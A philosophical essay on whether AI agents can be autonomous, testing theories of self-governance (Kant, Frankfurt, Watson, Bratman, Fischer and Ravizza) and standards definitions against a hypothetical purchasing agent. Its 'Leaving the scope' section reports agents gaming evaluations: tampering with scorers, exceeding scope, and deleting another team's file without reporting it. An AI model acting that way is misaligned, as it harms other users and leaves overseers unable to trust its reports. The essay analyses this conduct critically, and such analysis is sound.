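A functionalist would define a commitment by what it does. It persists, rules out some later options, and leads the agent to correct or explain any departure from the plan. Christian List and Frank Martela have each defended functional accounts of free will that some AI systems might satisfy. A purchasing agent that remembers nothing between orders has no commitments in this sense. But an agent with a memory could record a decision to use supplier A until June, turn down a slightly cheaper offer from B in April because of that decision, and report a breach if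 it bought from B by mistake.

Keshet would call this a simulation of commitment, because the agent has no point of view from which it accepts the plan as its own. The functionalist needs to explain what it takes to accept a plan as one's own, beyond storing it and acting on it. Keshet needs to explain what the agent would have to do differently if it really had accepted the plan, or why nothing it did could count as evidence of acceptance. The agent's use of a random number generator doesn't answer either question.

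## What self-governance requires

Keshet and the functionalists disagree about whether a machine could accept a plan as its own. Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, and their answers are theories of self-governance. They dispute what self-governance requires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that it does not guarantee having more options, or even knowing right from wrong.

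### Giving oneself the law

Immanuel Kant defined autonomy as the property of a will that is a law to itself. A law, for Kant, is a principle that every rational being could act on, so doing whatever one feels like is not autonomy. A will is heteronomous if it takes its rule from something it happens to want. For example, a man who tells the truth only to protect his reputation would lie if he were sure of getting away with it. An autonomous person would still tell the truth, because he could not will that everyone lie when it suits them.

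The first man's wish for a good name is his own, but Kant still calls his will heteronomous. A motive that comes from within is therefore not enough for autonomy. *About the Groundwork* adds that Kant applied "autonomous" and "heteronomous" to wills and principles, never to actions. In his usage, the question of autonomy applies to a buyer's will or principle, not to a single purchase.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant compares a person whose freedom consists only in having inner causes to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. Removing the causes would not make the person free, since exempting his actions from causal law would "hand him over to blind chance". Kant also allows that someone who knew a man's motives and circumstances completely could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, but maintains that the man would still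 be free.

Kant thinks people can govern themselves because causal necessity applies to them only as they appear in time. As things in themselves, outside time, they give themselves laws through reason. Many philosophers find the idea of a self outside time impossible to accept, but Kant thinks that without it a human being would be an automaton that someone else had built and wound up.

Another objection is that self-legislation is a paradox. If I make a law for myself, I can repeal it whenever I like, so it does not bind me. If something already obliges me to make this law, the authority belongs to that thing and not to me. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) reply in *Autonomy Without Paradox* that Kant never said we legislate the supreme principle of morality. As Kleingeld's *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law* explains, that principle belongs to the will a priori, and autonomy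 concerns more specific laws, such as the requirement to promote other people's happiness.

Some modern Kantians try to base all authority on self-legislation. O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that their accounts make self-legislation arbitrary. If no standard guides the choice of a law, it is hard to see how that choice differs from picking one at random.

### Wanting the will one has

Most later theories explain self-governance by how a person's attitudes fit together, without appealing to a self outside time. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have both first-order desires, which are desires to do something, and second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some other desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a certain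 desire to be one's will.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but not want the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he includes animals and very young children. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

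Frankfurt tests the theory on three addicts whose craving is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his struggle against it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would win even if he didn't want it to. But he takes the drug freely, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that the unwilling and willing addicts both lack control over their actions but differ in whether those actions express the self.

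Suppose the unwilling addict's craving fails at random, one day in ten. His behaviour then varies in the same circumstances, and on the lucky days he does what he wants, but this does not give him free will. Frankfurt writes that a person can feel the lack of this freedom when he realises that his will matches his volition by "only a happy chance".

### What makes the higher desire one's own

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) raises the best-known objection to this theory. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins. If a third-order desire has to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

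Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no question to ask at any higher level. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider higher levels. He adds that if the commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action, without needing higher-order desires.

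According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress, because an absence is not another desire that needs backing. But people also stop resisting a desire when they are worn out, which seems a poor reason to call it their own.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any value in doing so. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, produces her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is what moves her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on her values.

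We can better explain what makes these values her own than what makes desires her own. She can reject one of her values only on the basis of others she still holds. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything.

Watson uses decision theory to explain what valuing adds to calculation. On a view he associates with Hume, we can use reason to calculate probabilities and expected desirabilities from our initial values, but not to assess those values. On Plato's view, we also use reason to judge what is worth having. The purchasing agent calculates from given values when it combines prices and delivery times using the company's weights. Cummings's 2017 definition requires only this kind of calculation, so a system could satisfy it without valuing anything in Watson's sense.

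Choosing at random would not make an agent self-governing. Watson remarks that a kleptomaniac's desires to steal "may arise quite randomly". The kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because these desires operate independently of what he judges to be good, whether they arise randomly or predictably.

On this account, a random draw can count against an agent's self-governance. The purchasing agent scores supplier A above supplier B but still gives B more than a quarter of its orders. If the scores expressed its own judgement of which purchase was best, every order from B would go against that judgement. The exception is an agent that has judged it best to mix its choices, like the player of matching pennies.

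Watson's theory may also demand too much of children and people with Alzheimer's disease, a worry raised in Oxford University Press's study questions on Gary Watson. Watson can reply that free agency is a matter of degree, since he thinks human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnieszka Jaworska proposes caring, a structure that organises many separate emotions, as a less demanding basis for having a self. A patient who can no longer explain her idea of a good life may still care about her grandchildren in this way.

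### Plans and policies

Values often leave a choice open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in wartime who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He saw value in both and could not rank them. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, thinks that people settle such questions with plans, which guide their later deliberation. They also have policies about how much weight to give different considerations. Someone might resolve to ignore her career when deciding how to spend Sundays. She governs herself at a given moment if a coherent standpoint, including these plans and policies, guides her choice.

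A review of Bratman's earlier *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how policies are supposed to answer the regress objection. Plans refer forwards and backwards in time. Today's intention to travel tomorrow refers forwards to the intention the traveller will act on, and that later intention refers back to today's and carries it out. Such links help make someone the same person over time, so a policy has a better claim to represent her than a passing desire of any order.

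The reviewer doubts that one structure can explain both reflective and unreflective action. Suppose I have a policy of giving no weight to my desire for revenge. I may still reason that revenge is justified and act on that, because I am reasoning about revenge, not about my desire for it. Bratman holds that the policy rules out this reasoning as well as reasoning that appeals to the desire. The reviewer does not see how, and suggests that several structures may be involved.

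Bratman also asks what it takes to govern oneself over time. If Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother and later changes his mind, although he still cannot rank the two options, he acts at each moment on something he values. But his later conduct no longer follows his plan, and Bratman thinks this "shuffling" makes him less self-governing over time. This is a difficulty for the probabilistic criterion, because the young man acts differently on the same reasons, and Bratman counts that against self-governance in cases like his.

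Bratman argues that a planner cares about governing herself over time, which resembles acting with other people on a shared plan. This is his answer to the possible objection that sticking to a plan for its own sake is only a kind of tidiness. The planner need not be rigid. A law student who learns something new can switch from criminal law to tort law and keep her larger plan of earning a degree.

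A self-governing agent should not carry out every intention. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone earns a large reward just for intending to drink a disgusting toxin, and receives the money before the time comes to drink it. Bratman thinks she would later regret drinking it, so drinking it would not be part of governing herself over time. By contrast, someone who resolves to have only one glass of wine at a party will not regret resisting the temptation to have more.

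### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires "guidance control", which depends on the process that produces an action rather than on the agent's endorsement of it. This process, or mechanism, must respond to reasons. It must recognise them in a regular and intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and in at least one possible situation it must lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which means roughly that she has come to see herself as the source of what it does and as a fair target for praise and blame.

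In one of their examples, Sally is driving a car with dual controls and turns right. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have made the car turn right. Sally guided the car even though she could not have brought about a different result, so guidance control does not require that more than one outcome be possible.

Alfred Mele objects that requiring only one possible response makes the test too weak. He imagines a man with agoraphobia who will not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if it caught fire. The man passes the test, yet he hardly seems to control whether he stays at home. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, and that his ordinary one does not respond in the required way. Whether the man passes then depends on how we tell mechanisms apart, and Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for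 doing so.

Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, makes responsiveness to genuine reasons and values central to autonomy. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts views like this, which require an ability to revise one's values by objective standards, with views that allow any values a person accepts on her own. Frankfurt's theory is closer to the second kind, since he says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. He could therefore accept a volition formed on a whim, but it would matter because it was the person's preference about her own will, not because a whim is unpredictable.

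The purchasing agent responds to some reasons through its probabilities. If A's prices rise and its score falls from 2 to 0, the probability of buying from A falls from 0.731 to 0.269. The random draw that follows does not respond to anything, so if B's warehouse flooded and its score fell to five points below A's, the agent would still order from B about once in 150 times. In this case, the agent would be more responsive to reasons if it always chose the supplier with the higher score.

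### Relations with other people

Relational accounts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under feminist philosophy, hold that autonomy depends on a person's relationships as well as her own psychology. On some accounts the dependence is causal, because people learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement through upbringing and friendship, and years of humiliation can destroy that trust. Others hold that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that a wife who lives in complete subservience to her husband is not autonomous, even if she endorses the arrangement after careful thought.

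Critics worry that this view denies autonomy to people who have made the best of a bad situation, and that it invites others to overrule them. A relational theorist can reply that the remedy is to end the domination, which does not require overruling the person who suffers it. If the wife tossed a coin to choose among the things her husband permits, she would be just as subservient.

### Determinism and degrees

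None of these theories makes random choice sufficient for self-governance, but they disagree about determinism. Kant thinks that determinism would exclude freedom if people existed only in time. Frankfurt considers his theory neutral about determinism, because a person could come to have the will she wants through either earlier causes or chance. Watson argues that the ordinary difference between free and unfree actions has nothing to do with determinism, though he does not claim to have defended compatibilism. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people could be responsible in a deterministic world even if they could never do otherwise. Bratman's account describes what plans do, and plans could do the same things in a deterministic world. A libertarian could accept much of what these theories require and also require indeterminism.

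The theories also differ on whether self-governance comes in degrees. Kant attributes autonomy to every rational being as such, which leaves little room for partial autonomy. Fischer and Ravizza set a threshold for responsibility. On Frankfurt's view, adults can act wantonly more or less often, and Watson and Bratman explicitly allow for degrees.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* uses the gradual development of children to argue that determinism is irrelevant. A child becomes a responsible person little by little, whereas an event is either determined or not. Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to describe growing up as a patchy escape from determinism.

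Raising the purchasing agent's temperature would make its choices more random, but it would not give the agent any new values, plans or sensitivity to reasons. So although randomness comes in degrees, as a defender of the probabilistic criterion might point out, none of these theories would count a more random agent as more self-governing.

### Settling an even choice with a coin

People sometimes govern themselves by chance. Suppose a woman has found two flats at the same rent. One has better light and the other is closer to her work, and after a week of thinking she still has no preference. She decides that more thought would be a waste of time, assigns heads to the bright flat and tails to the near one, and tosses a coin. It lands heads, and she signs the lease for the bright flat.

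When someone tosses a coin to choose between two flats, the coin determines which one she gets, but she governs herself in deciding to toss it, setting the options and accepting the result. Frankfurt could point out that she wants the toss to settle what she does. On Watson's account, she judges that tossing is the sensible thing to do. Bratman could describe the toss as part of a plan that she carries out. Her decision also responds to reasons, because she would not have tossed the coin if she had found damp in one of the flats.

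When a woman tosses a coin to choose between two flats, how far she governs herself doesn't depend on whether the toss is random. She would govern herself just as much if a physicist could predict the result. She would govern herself less if the landlord tossed the coin and assigned her a flat without asking, even if the odds and the flat she got were the same.

Accepting the result matters too. If she keeps tossing the coin and switching flats, she is shuffling like Sartre's young man. But if she sees heads and realises with dismay that she wanted the near flat all along, she has learned that the choice was not even and has a good reason to ignore the coin. She would also misuse the coin if she let it decide whether to keep a promise she thinks she ought to keep.

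The company has done for the purchasing agent what the woman did for herself. It decided to use a draw, approved the two suppliers, and programmed the agent to place whatever order the draw selects. The agent contributes more than the coin because its supplier scores set the odds. But it did not decide to use a draw, and it cannot ignore the random number when one supplier is clearly better.

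## Whether governance from outside rules out autonomy

The purchasing agent is not autonomous by the governance criterion, because the company has authority over its goals and limits. But soldiers follow orders and citizens obey laws that other people wrote, and few of us would deny that they govern themselves to some extent. Either the criterion is too strict, or the agent lacks something soldiers and citizens have.

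### Three versions of the criterion

The strictest definition of autonomy comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that operates under such outside constraint is heteronomous. An AI agent is defined separately, as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The purchasing agent is an AI agent in this sense, but it is not autonomous, because it cannot start buying furniture or decide that the office should use less paper.

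ISO/IEC also list probabilistic reasoning, along with fuzzy logic and machine learning, as a technique of "soft computing", which makes problems easier to solve by tolerating imprecision and uncertainty. They don't connect it with autonomy. A draft amendment would only add terms for generative AI, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a notice from the German standards body DIN.

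On these definitions, a system can be neither autonomous nor heteronomous, or both. A thermostat in an abandoned house is neither, because it cannot change its goal and nobody is there to constrain it. A system that works under supervision but could change its goal if people left it alone is both, like many human employees.

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, advises against calling driving systems autonomous. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives two reasons, only one of which is about governance. The first is that the word has become too loose. Robotics researchers used it for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", but people gradually applied it to anything automated. This looser use hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from a server.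 A car that does is "cooperative", while one that performs all its functions by itself may be autonomous in the researchers' sense.

The second reason is that autonomy in jurisprudence means the capacity for self-governance, which even the most advanced driving systems lack. They "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users". Obedience to users is a good reason to deny that a car governs itself, but running on algorithms is a poor one, because a program that chose its own goals would also run on an algorithm. If running on algorithms ruled out self-governance, no computer could govern itself, whatever authority people gave it.

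George Nicols, a Toyota engineer who has worked on the standard, gave the poor reason when he told Mobility Engineering in 2022 that automated vehicles are not self-governing because they "follow an algorithm". In the same article, Sharath Reddy of the parts supplier Magna used "autonomous" for a vehicle that operates under all conditions without human supervision, which is operational independence. Usage among vehicle engineers evidently still varies despite the advice. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard was still current in March 2026, although a revision of the version shared with ISO began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

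On Ferreira's more lenient version, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it. He separates three things that people often confuse: where an agent's goals came from, who owns it, and who retains authority over how it pursues those goals. Only the last determines whether the agent is autonomous. A software firm might own an agent and be able to switch it off while a customer holds the mandate. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent may no longer act for her, but it can keep running. A car whose owner picks the destination and can override the trip is delegated rather than autonomous, even if it drives without help. An agent whose maker kept no authority over it is autonomous from the start.

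ISO/IEC defines autonomy by what a system can do, while Ferreira defines it by what other people have the authority to do. The game-playing program that Ferreira classes as autonomous does not meet ISO/IEC's definition, because it cannot change its goal of winning.

### Six powers

"Governance" covers at least six powers, and different parties can hold them. For the purchasing agent, choosing the next action means picking A or B for today's order. Making the plan means spreading a month of orders over suppliers and days. Setting the goal means deciding to keep the stockroom full at low cost. Setting the scope means fixing the budget and the list of suppliers. Revising the standards means changing what counts as a good purchase, for example by giving more weight to speed. Revoking permission means withdrawing the agent's authority to buy anything.

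The table compares the agent with four other cases. The fixed workflow is a script that emails the same order to supplier A every Monday. The self-play program plays both sides of a game and raises the probability of moves that led to wins. The soldier has orders to hold a bridge, and the citizen lives under the laws of a democracy.

| Power | Purchasing agent | Fixed workflow | Self-play program | Soldier | Citizen |
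|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next action | agent | company, in advance | program | soldier, within her orders | citizen |
| Making the plan | agent | company, in advance | program | mostly officers | citizen |
| Setting the goal | company | company | designers | commanders | citizen |
| Setting the scope | company | company | designers | commanders and lawmakers | lawmakers, whom citizens elect |
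| Revising the standards | company | company | program for good play, designers for winning | army for its rules, soldier for her conscience | citizen |
| Revoking permission | company | company | whoever runs it | commanders | courts, for some activities |

The random draw affects only how the purchasing agent exercises the first power, so removing the draw would not change any entry in the agent's column.

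A goal at one level can be a means at another. SAE International divides driving into strategic decisions (destination and route), tactical decisions (such as when to overtake) and operational decisions (such as small steering corrections). Its definition of the driving task excludes strategic decisions because they belong to the user. In a fleet of driverless taxis, however, software may choose the route and even the destination, for purposes a dispatcher has defined. The destination is then the goal of the steering, but also a means to the dispatcher's purposes. In the table, "setting the goal" refers to the final goal, which the system does not pursue for the sake of another.

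A system can operate in a wide range of conditions without being able to set its own goals. A car at Level 5, SAE International's highest level of driving automation, can drive on any road that an ordinary driver could reasonably manage, but somebody still has to tell it where to go.

Two parties can also share a power. If a passenger asks to take over the wheel in a tight bend, a highly automated car may hand over control gradually, as she shows that she is steering properly. For a few seconds, the car rather than the passenger determines who drives. The car can delay the handover because its designers gave it that ability, and they could remove it in the next version.

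An agent can have one part of the robotics researchers' "ability and authority" without the other. If the company let its agent buy from any supplier but forgot to update an ordering tool that accepts only A and B, the agent would have the authority to buy from C but not the ability. If the tool accepted orders to C but the company had forbidden them, the agent would have the ability but not the authority. The soldier, too, is able to walk away from the bridge but lacks the authority to do so.

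### The soldier and the citizen

The soldier fails the governance criterion on a strict reading. She did not decide that the bridge was worth holding, she did not write the rules about when she may shoot, and she cannot end her service whenever she likes.

She can still judge what her commanders ask of her. If they order her to fire on civilians, she can refuse and accept the punishment. If she holds the bridge, she may do so because she thinks an army could not function if each soldier picked her own objectives. Her commanders set the goal, but whether she pursues it depends partly on standards she applies herself. She works under outside control and can abandon her assigned goal, so ISO/IEC's definitions would make her both heteronomous and autonomous, which seems a fair description.

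A defender of the strict reading could argue that a soldier who enlisted governs herself through her commanders, because their authority over her was originally hers and she freely gave it to them. This works for a volunteer, but not for a conscript who never agreed to serve. He may govern himself less than she does, but he can still recognise and refuse an unlawful order, so he does not seem to have lost self-governance completely.

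Consent does not explain the citizen's case either, since most people are born under their laws. She has a vote, but one vote among millions gives her very little authority over the law. If a new government abolished elections, she would lose an important political right. She could still decide, for reasons she had thought about, to become a nurse, give up smoking or raise her children in her grandmother's religion.

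A further defence is that the law limits the citizen without directing her, whereas the company tells its agent what to achieve. This difference between limits and goals explains why the citizen keeps more room for self-governance than the soldier. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the soldier's commanders direct her too.

Autonomy does seem to require a narrower power, the ability to assess other people's demands by standards one can revise and to act on the result. Suppose the army gave the soldier a drug that made her carry out every order without being able to consider whether she should. She would still choose where to put her feet on the bridge, perhaps very skilfully, but she would not be governing herself. The purchasing agent resembles the drugged soldier because it compares suppliers by the company's weights but has no standard by which to judge the weights or the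 job.

So the governance criterion should allow others to set an agent's goals and limits. Most theories of self-governance are compatible with this narrower version, since they concern how a person relates to her own motives rather than whether anyone has given her instructions. This version is also harder to apply, because an organisation chart that shows who sets a budget won't show whether an agent has standards of its own.

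### Answering to nobody

Suppose the company goes bankrupt and the staff leave, but nobody closes the agent's account. The agent keeps ordering paper until the money runs out. No one is left to set its budget or revoke its permission, so it is accountable to nobody. But the agent has not gained the authority the company lost, because it still has the same goal, weights and two suppliers, and is no more able to change them than before.

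An agent therefore does not govern itself merely because nothing outside governs it. A soldier whose army had collapsed could ask herself whether there was still any point in holding the bridge, but the agent cannot ask whether there is any point in buying paper, even after its principal has disappeared.

This example is a problem for Ferreira's version in particular. If nobody can exercise the mandate, his definition seems to make the agent autonomous from the day the company dissolves, although the program has not changed. The abandoned agent would violate his separate requirement that every deployed agent have an identifiable owner who can shut it down, but that requirement is meant to ensure accountability and is not part of his definition of autonomy. A defender of the original criterion has an easier answer, because it requires the system itself to hold the authority, and the abandoned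 agent holds none.

Ferreira's own example, the self-play program, raises a similar difficulty. Ferreira writes that the program's goals are its own and that it answers to no principal, but in the table it has almost the same powers as the purchasing agent. The program works out for itself what good play is, and it may abandon an opening it favoured a thousand games earlier, but it cannot decide that playing beautifully matters more than winning.

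A typical self-play program probably does not meet his condition. He holds that if an owner records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them, the owner is a principal and the agent is delegated. A laboratory that trains a game program usually keeps this authority. Its staff wrote the rule that a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and they could reverse the scores and train the program to lose.

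Ferreira counts the temperature setting on a thermostat as a minimal mandate, because the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change it at will. He calls the thermostat a "delegated system" because it falls short of being an agent. If choosing 20 degrees gives a device a task, it is hard to see why choosing chess and a scoring rule does not. This weakens his possible reply that a mandate requires someone to authorise a system to carry out a task on their behalf, whereas the staff merely built a program that has a goal. His verdict is more convincing for a program whose makers have given up all authority over its goal, but laboratories seldom do that.

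Even then, the program's status could change without any change in the program. It would become delegated if it entered a tournament on a sponsor's behalf, and autonomous again when the sponsor withdrew, though it might play the same moves for the same reasons throughout. This is no objection if the aim is to classify relations of authority. An employee becomes self-employed by resigning, even though her character stays the same. Ferreira wants to know who must answer for an agent's behaviour, which depends partly on whether the agent has a principal. But an agent without a principal does not necessarily govern itself.

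### Where the mechanism ends

If governance has to lie inside the system, we need to know where the system ends. The boundary can affect even the simpler question of whether a system is self-sufficient. A car that gets its maps from a server depends on outside help if the system is the car alone, but not if it includes the server. Whether SAE International's term "cooperative" applies therefore depends on what we count as the system.

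The problem is harder for limits. Suppose the company wants its agent never to buy from supplier C. It could program the ordering tool to reject such orders, or include "do not buy from C" in the instructions given to the language model before each order. It could also pay a developer to train the model on thousands of examples until it stopped proposing C. Training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

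After the training, nothing outside the model stops it from buying from C. The rule is as much part of the model as its knowledge of what paper is. But moving the rule inside the model does not by itself make the agent self-governing, because the company wanted the same thing in both cases and the agent has no more say in the rule than it had with the ordering tool.

Judging autonomy by the location of a limit also gives the wrong answer for people. A woman who does not want to drive drunk might give her car keys to a friend before a party. The friend then limits what she can do, but she is still governing herself, because she chose that limit for her own reasons.

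Whoever can set and change a rule should therefore count as governing the agent, wherever the rule is stored. By this test, people govern the agent under all three ways of excluding supplier C. The company can edit the tool or the instructions, and the developer can retrain the model, but the agent can't do any of these.

The test becomes less clear when an agent keeps learning while it works. After a year of late deliveries, such an agent might revise one of its standards by giving more weight to speed, even though no one at the company decided that it should. A critic could reply that the developer still governs the revision, having written the agent's learning procedure. But people did not design how their own brains learn either, and if self-governance required authority over every rule behind every revision, nobody would have it. The critic has to say at which level the authority must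 lie and why, and the definitions from ISO/IEC, SAE International and Ferreira do not settle this.

Ferreira proposes enforcing the most important limits as hard limits outside the learned system and letting an agent change them only with explicit approval. "It may not learn its way out of them," he writes. One practical reason is that an ordering tool that rejects supplier C makes the probability of an order from C zero, whereas training may only make an attempt very unlikely. If a trained model still tries to buy from C once in 10,000 orders, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 orders is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

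Rules in the weights also make refusals hard to interpret. Suppose a buyer tells the purchasing agent to forge an invoice, and it declines. This looks like the soldier who will not fire on civilians. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for forgery, so the refusal may only be a limit that somebody else set. Ferreira attributes the refusals of a chatbot without lasting memory to constraints on its behaviour, because they depend on the current request alone. An agent that remembered earlier requests and weighed them would be a less obvious case.

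### Leaving the scope

An agent that breaks its limits may seem to have escaped outside governance, and recent tests provide many examples. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

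Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The agent in this example exceeded its scope while pursuing the goal it had received. It did not decide that freeing up space was a bad idea, or that some other aim mattered more. The people who set the task failed to make the agent respect a limit, but a failure of outside control is different from self-rule.

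An agent's cheating rate is not evidence for or against self-governance. Gemini 3.8 Flash left the scope nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but that does not show that it is more self-governing. The patient who follows her physiotherapist's instructions governs herself because she accepts them, and an agent with standards of its own might stay within its scope for a similar reason.

Different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average. A model would score 8 per cent if it cheated every time in two of 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or if it cheated in 8 per cent of the runs of every scenario. The first pattern would suggest a stable tendency to cheat in certain situations, while the second might mean that the random choice of words sometimes leads the model into a shortcut. Neither pattern would be enough to show self-rule, but the second would be especially weak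 evidence for it, because the model would be breaking and keeping the same rule in the same circumstances.

The three versions of the criterion handle cheating differently. For Ferreira, an agent that exceeds its authority is still delegated, because the mandate remains in force when the agent violates it, just as an employee who steals from her employer is still an employee. He distinguishes such violations from what he calls agency loss, in which an agent stays within its authority but serves its principal less well than it could. On his view, neither makes the agent autonomous. If the purchasing agent buys from the forbidden supplier C, it commits a violation. If it buys from A when B would have suited the company better, that is agency loss.

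ISO/IEC's wording is less helpful here, because an agent that leaves its intended domain without anyone intervening could seem to have modified that domain. "Modifying" is better read as adopting a new domain or goal, which takes more than leaving the old one. Otherwise, a robot mower that rolled through a gap in the hedge into the neighbour's garden would count as autonomous. SAE International's second reason is also hard to apply to a cheating agent, because it no longer obeys its users' commands in every respect. That disobedience alone should not make it count as self-governing.

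Agents' reports about their own cheating could be relevant, since a person who breaks a rule on principle can usually explain why. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on computer security tasks and counted going outside the permitted scope or taking a prohibited action as cheating. All five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models said the cheating was wrong in less than half of cases.

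This result is hard to use as evidence of self-governance. A model that does not call its cheating wrong might reject the rule, but it might also have a poor record of what it did or have learned to give reassuring answers. If it calls the cheating wrong and then cheats again, it has at best a standard that does not guide its conduct. The model's explanation would support self-governance only if it matched what the model does in other situations.

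Better evidence would come from an agent that went outside its assigned scope even though this made it do worse at its assigned goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete every file above a certain size and scores it by the space it frees. The agent spares a large file because another team needs it, reports what it has done and accepts the lower score. It does the same when the testers reword the instructions, and when it has no reason to think that anyone is watching. This would resemble the soldier's refusal much more closely than the cheating does, because the agent would be acting on a consideration that its orders excluded. A sceptic could still suggest that a developer had trained it to protect other people's files. Whether the agent acted autonomously would then depend on whether a standard that someone else instilled can be its own.

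## Whether goals given by designers can be an agent's own

An agent that spares other people's files at the cost of a lower score may do so only because a developer trained it to, and that is one reason to deny that it governs itself. The argument from origin goes as follows:

1. Other people installed the system's goals.
2. Goals that other people installed are not the system's own.
3. A system that acts on goals that are not its own does not govern itself.
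4. Therefore the system does not govern itself.

The first premise is true of the purchasing agent and of nearly every other AI system. The third follows from the definition of self-governance. The second is disputed. Taken literally, it implausibly implies that a woman who returns a lost wallet because her parents taught her to be honest is not acting on a value of her own.

Covrigaru and Lindsay, like Ferreira, set aside the origin of goals, but neither account explains what makes a goal an agent's own. Philosophers of free will have addressed this question more directly, through stories about people who are designed or manipulated by someone else.

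### Ernie and Professor Plum

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) quotes and criticises a story by Alfred Mele about a goddess called Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and present state. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. When the time comes, he does what Diana planned because he has thought about it and judged it best.

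The first premise of Mele's *zygote argument* is that Ernie is not free or responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote. The second is that the origin of his zygote does not differ significantly from that of an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is free. To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which blind forces produce the same zygote and Ernie leads the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over what caused the zygote or what the laws of nature are. Mele takes no position on whether Ernie is free.

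Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases, which Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, set out in full. In each of them Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish just before he considers what to do.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
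- In Case 3, his community trained him to reason this way before he was able to resist.
- In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. His desire to kill White agrees with his second-order desires, and he would not have killed him if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that neither is anyone else whose choices are determined by earlier events.

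In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom rules out the button giving Plum an irresistible urge by supposing that the neuroscientists calculate the smallest dose of selfishness that would lead him to kill White, 15 units, and supply exactly that. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live. Pereboom admits that a compatibilist could still find Plum responsible without being irrational.

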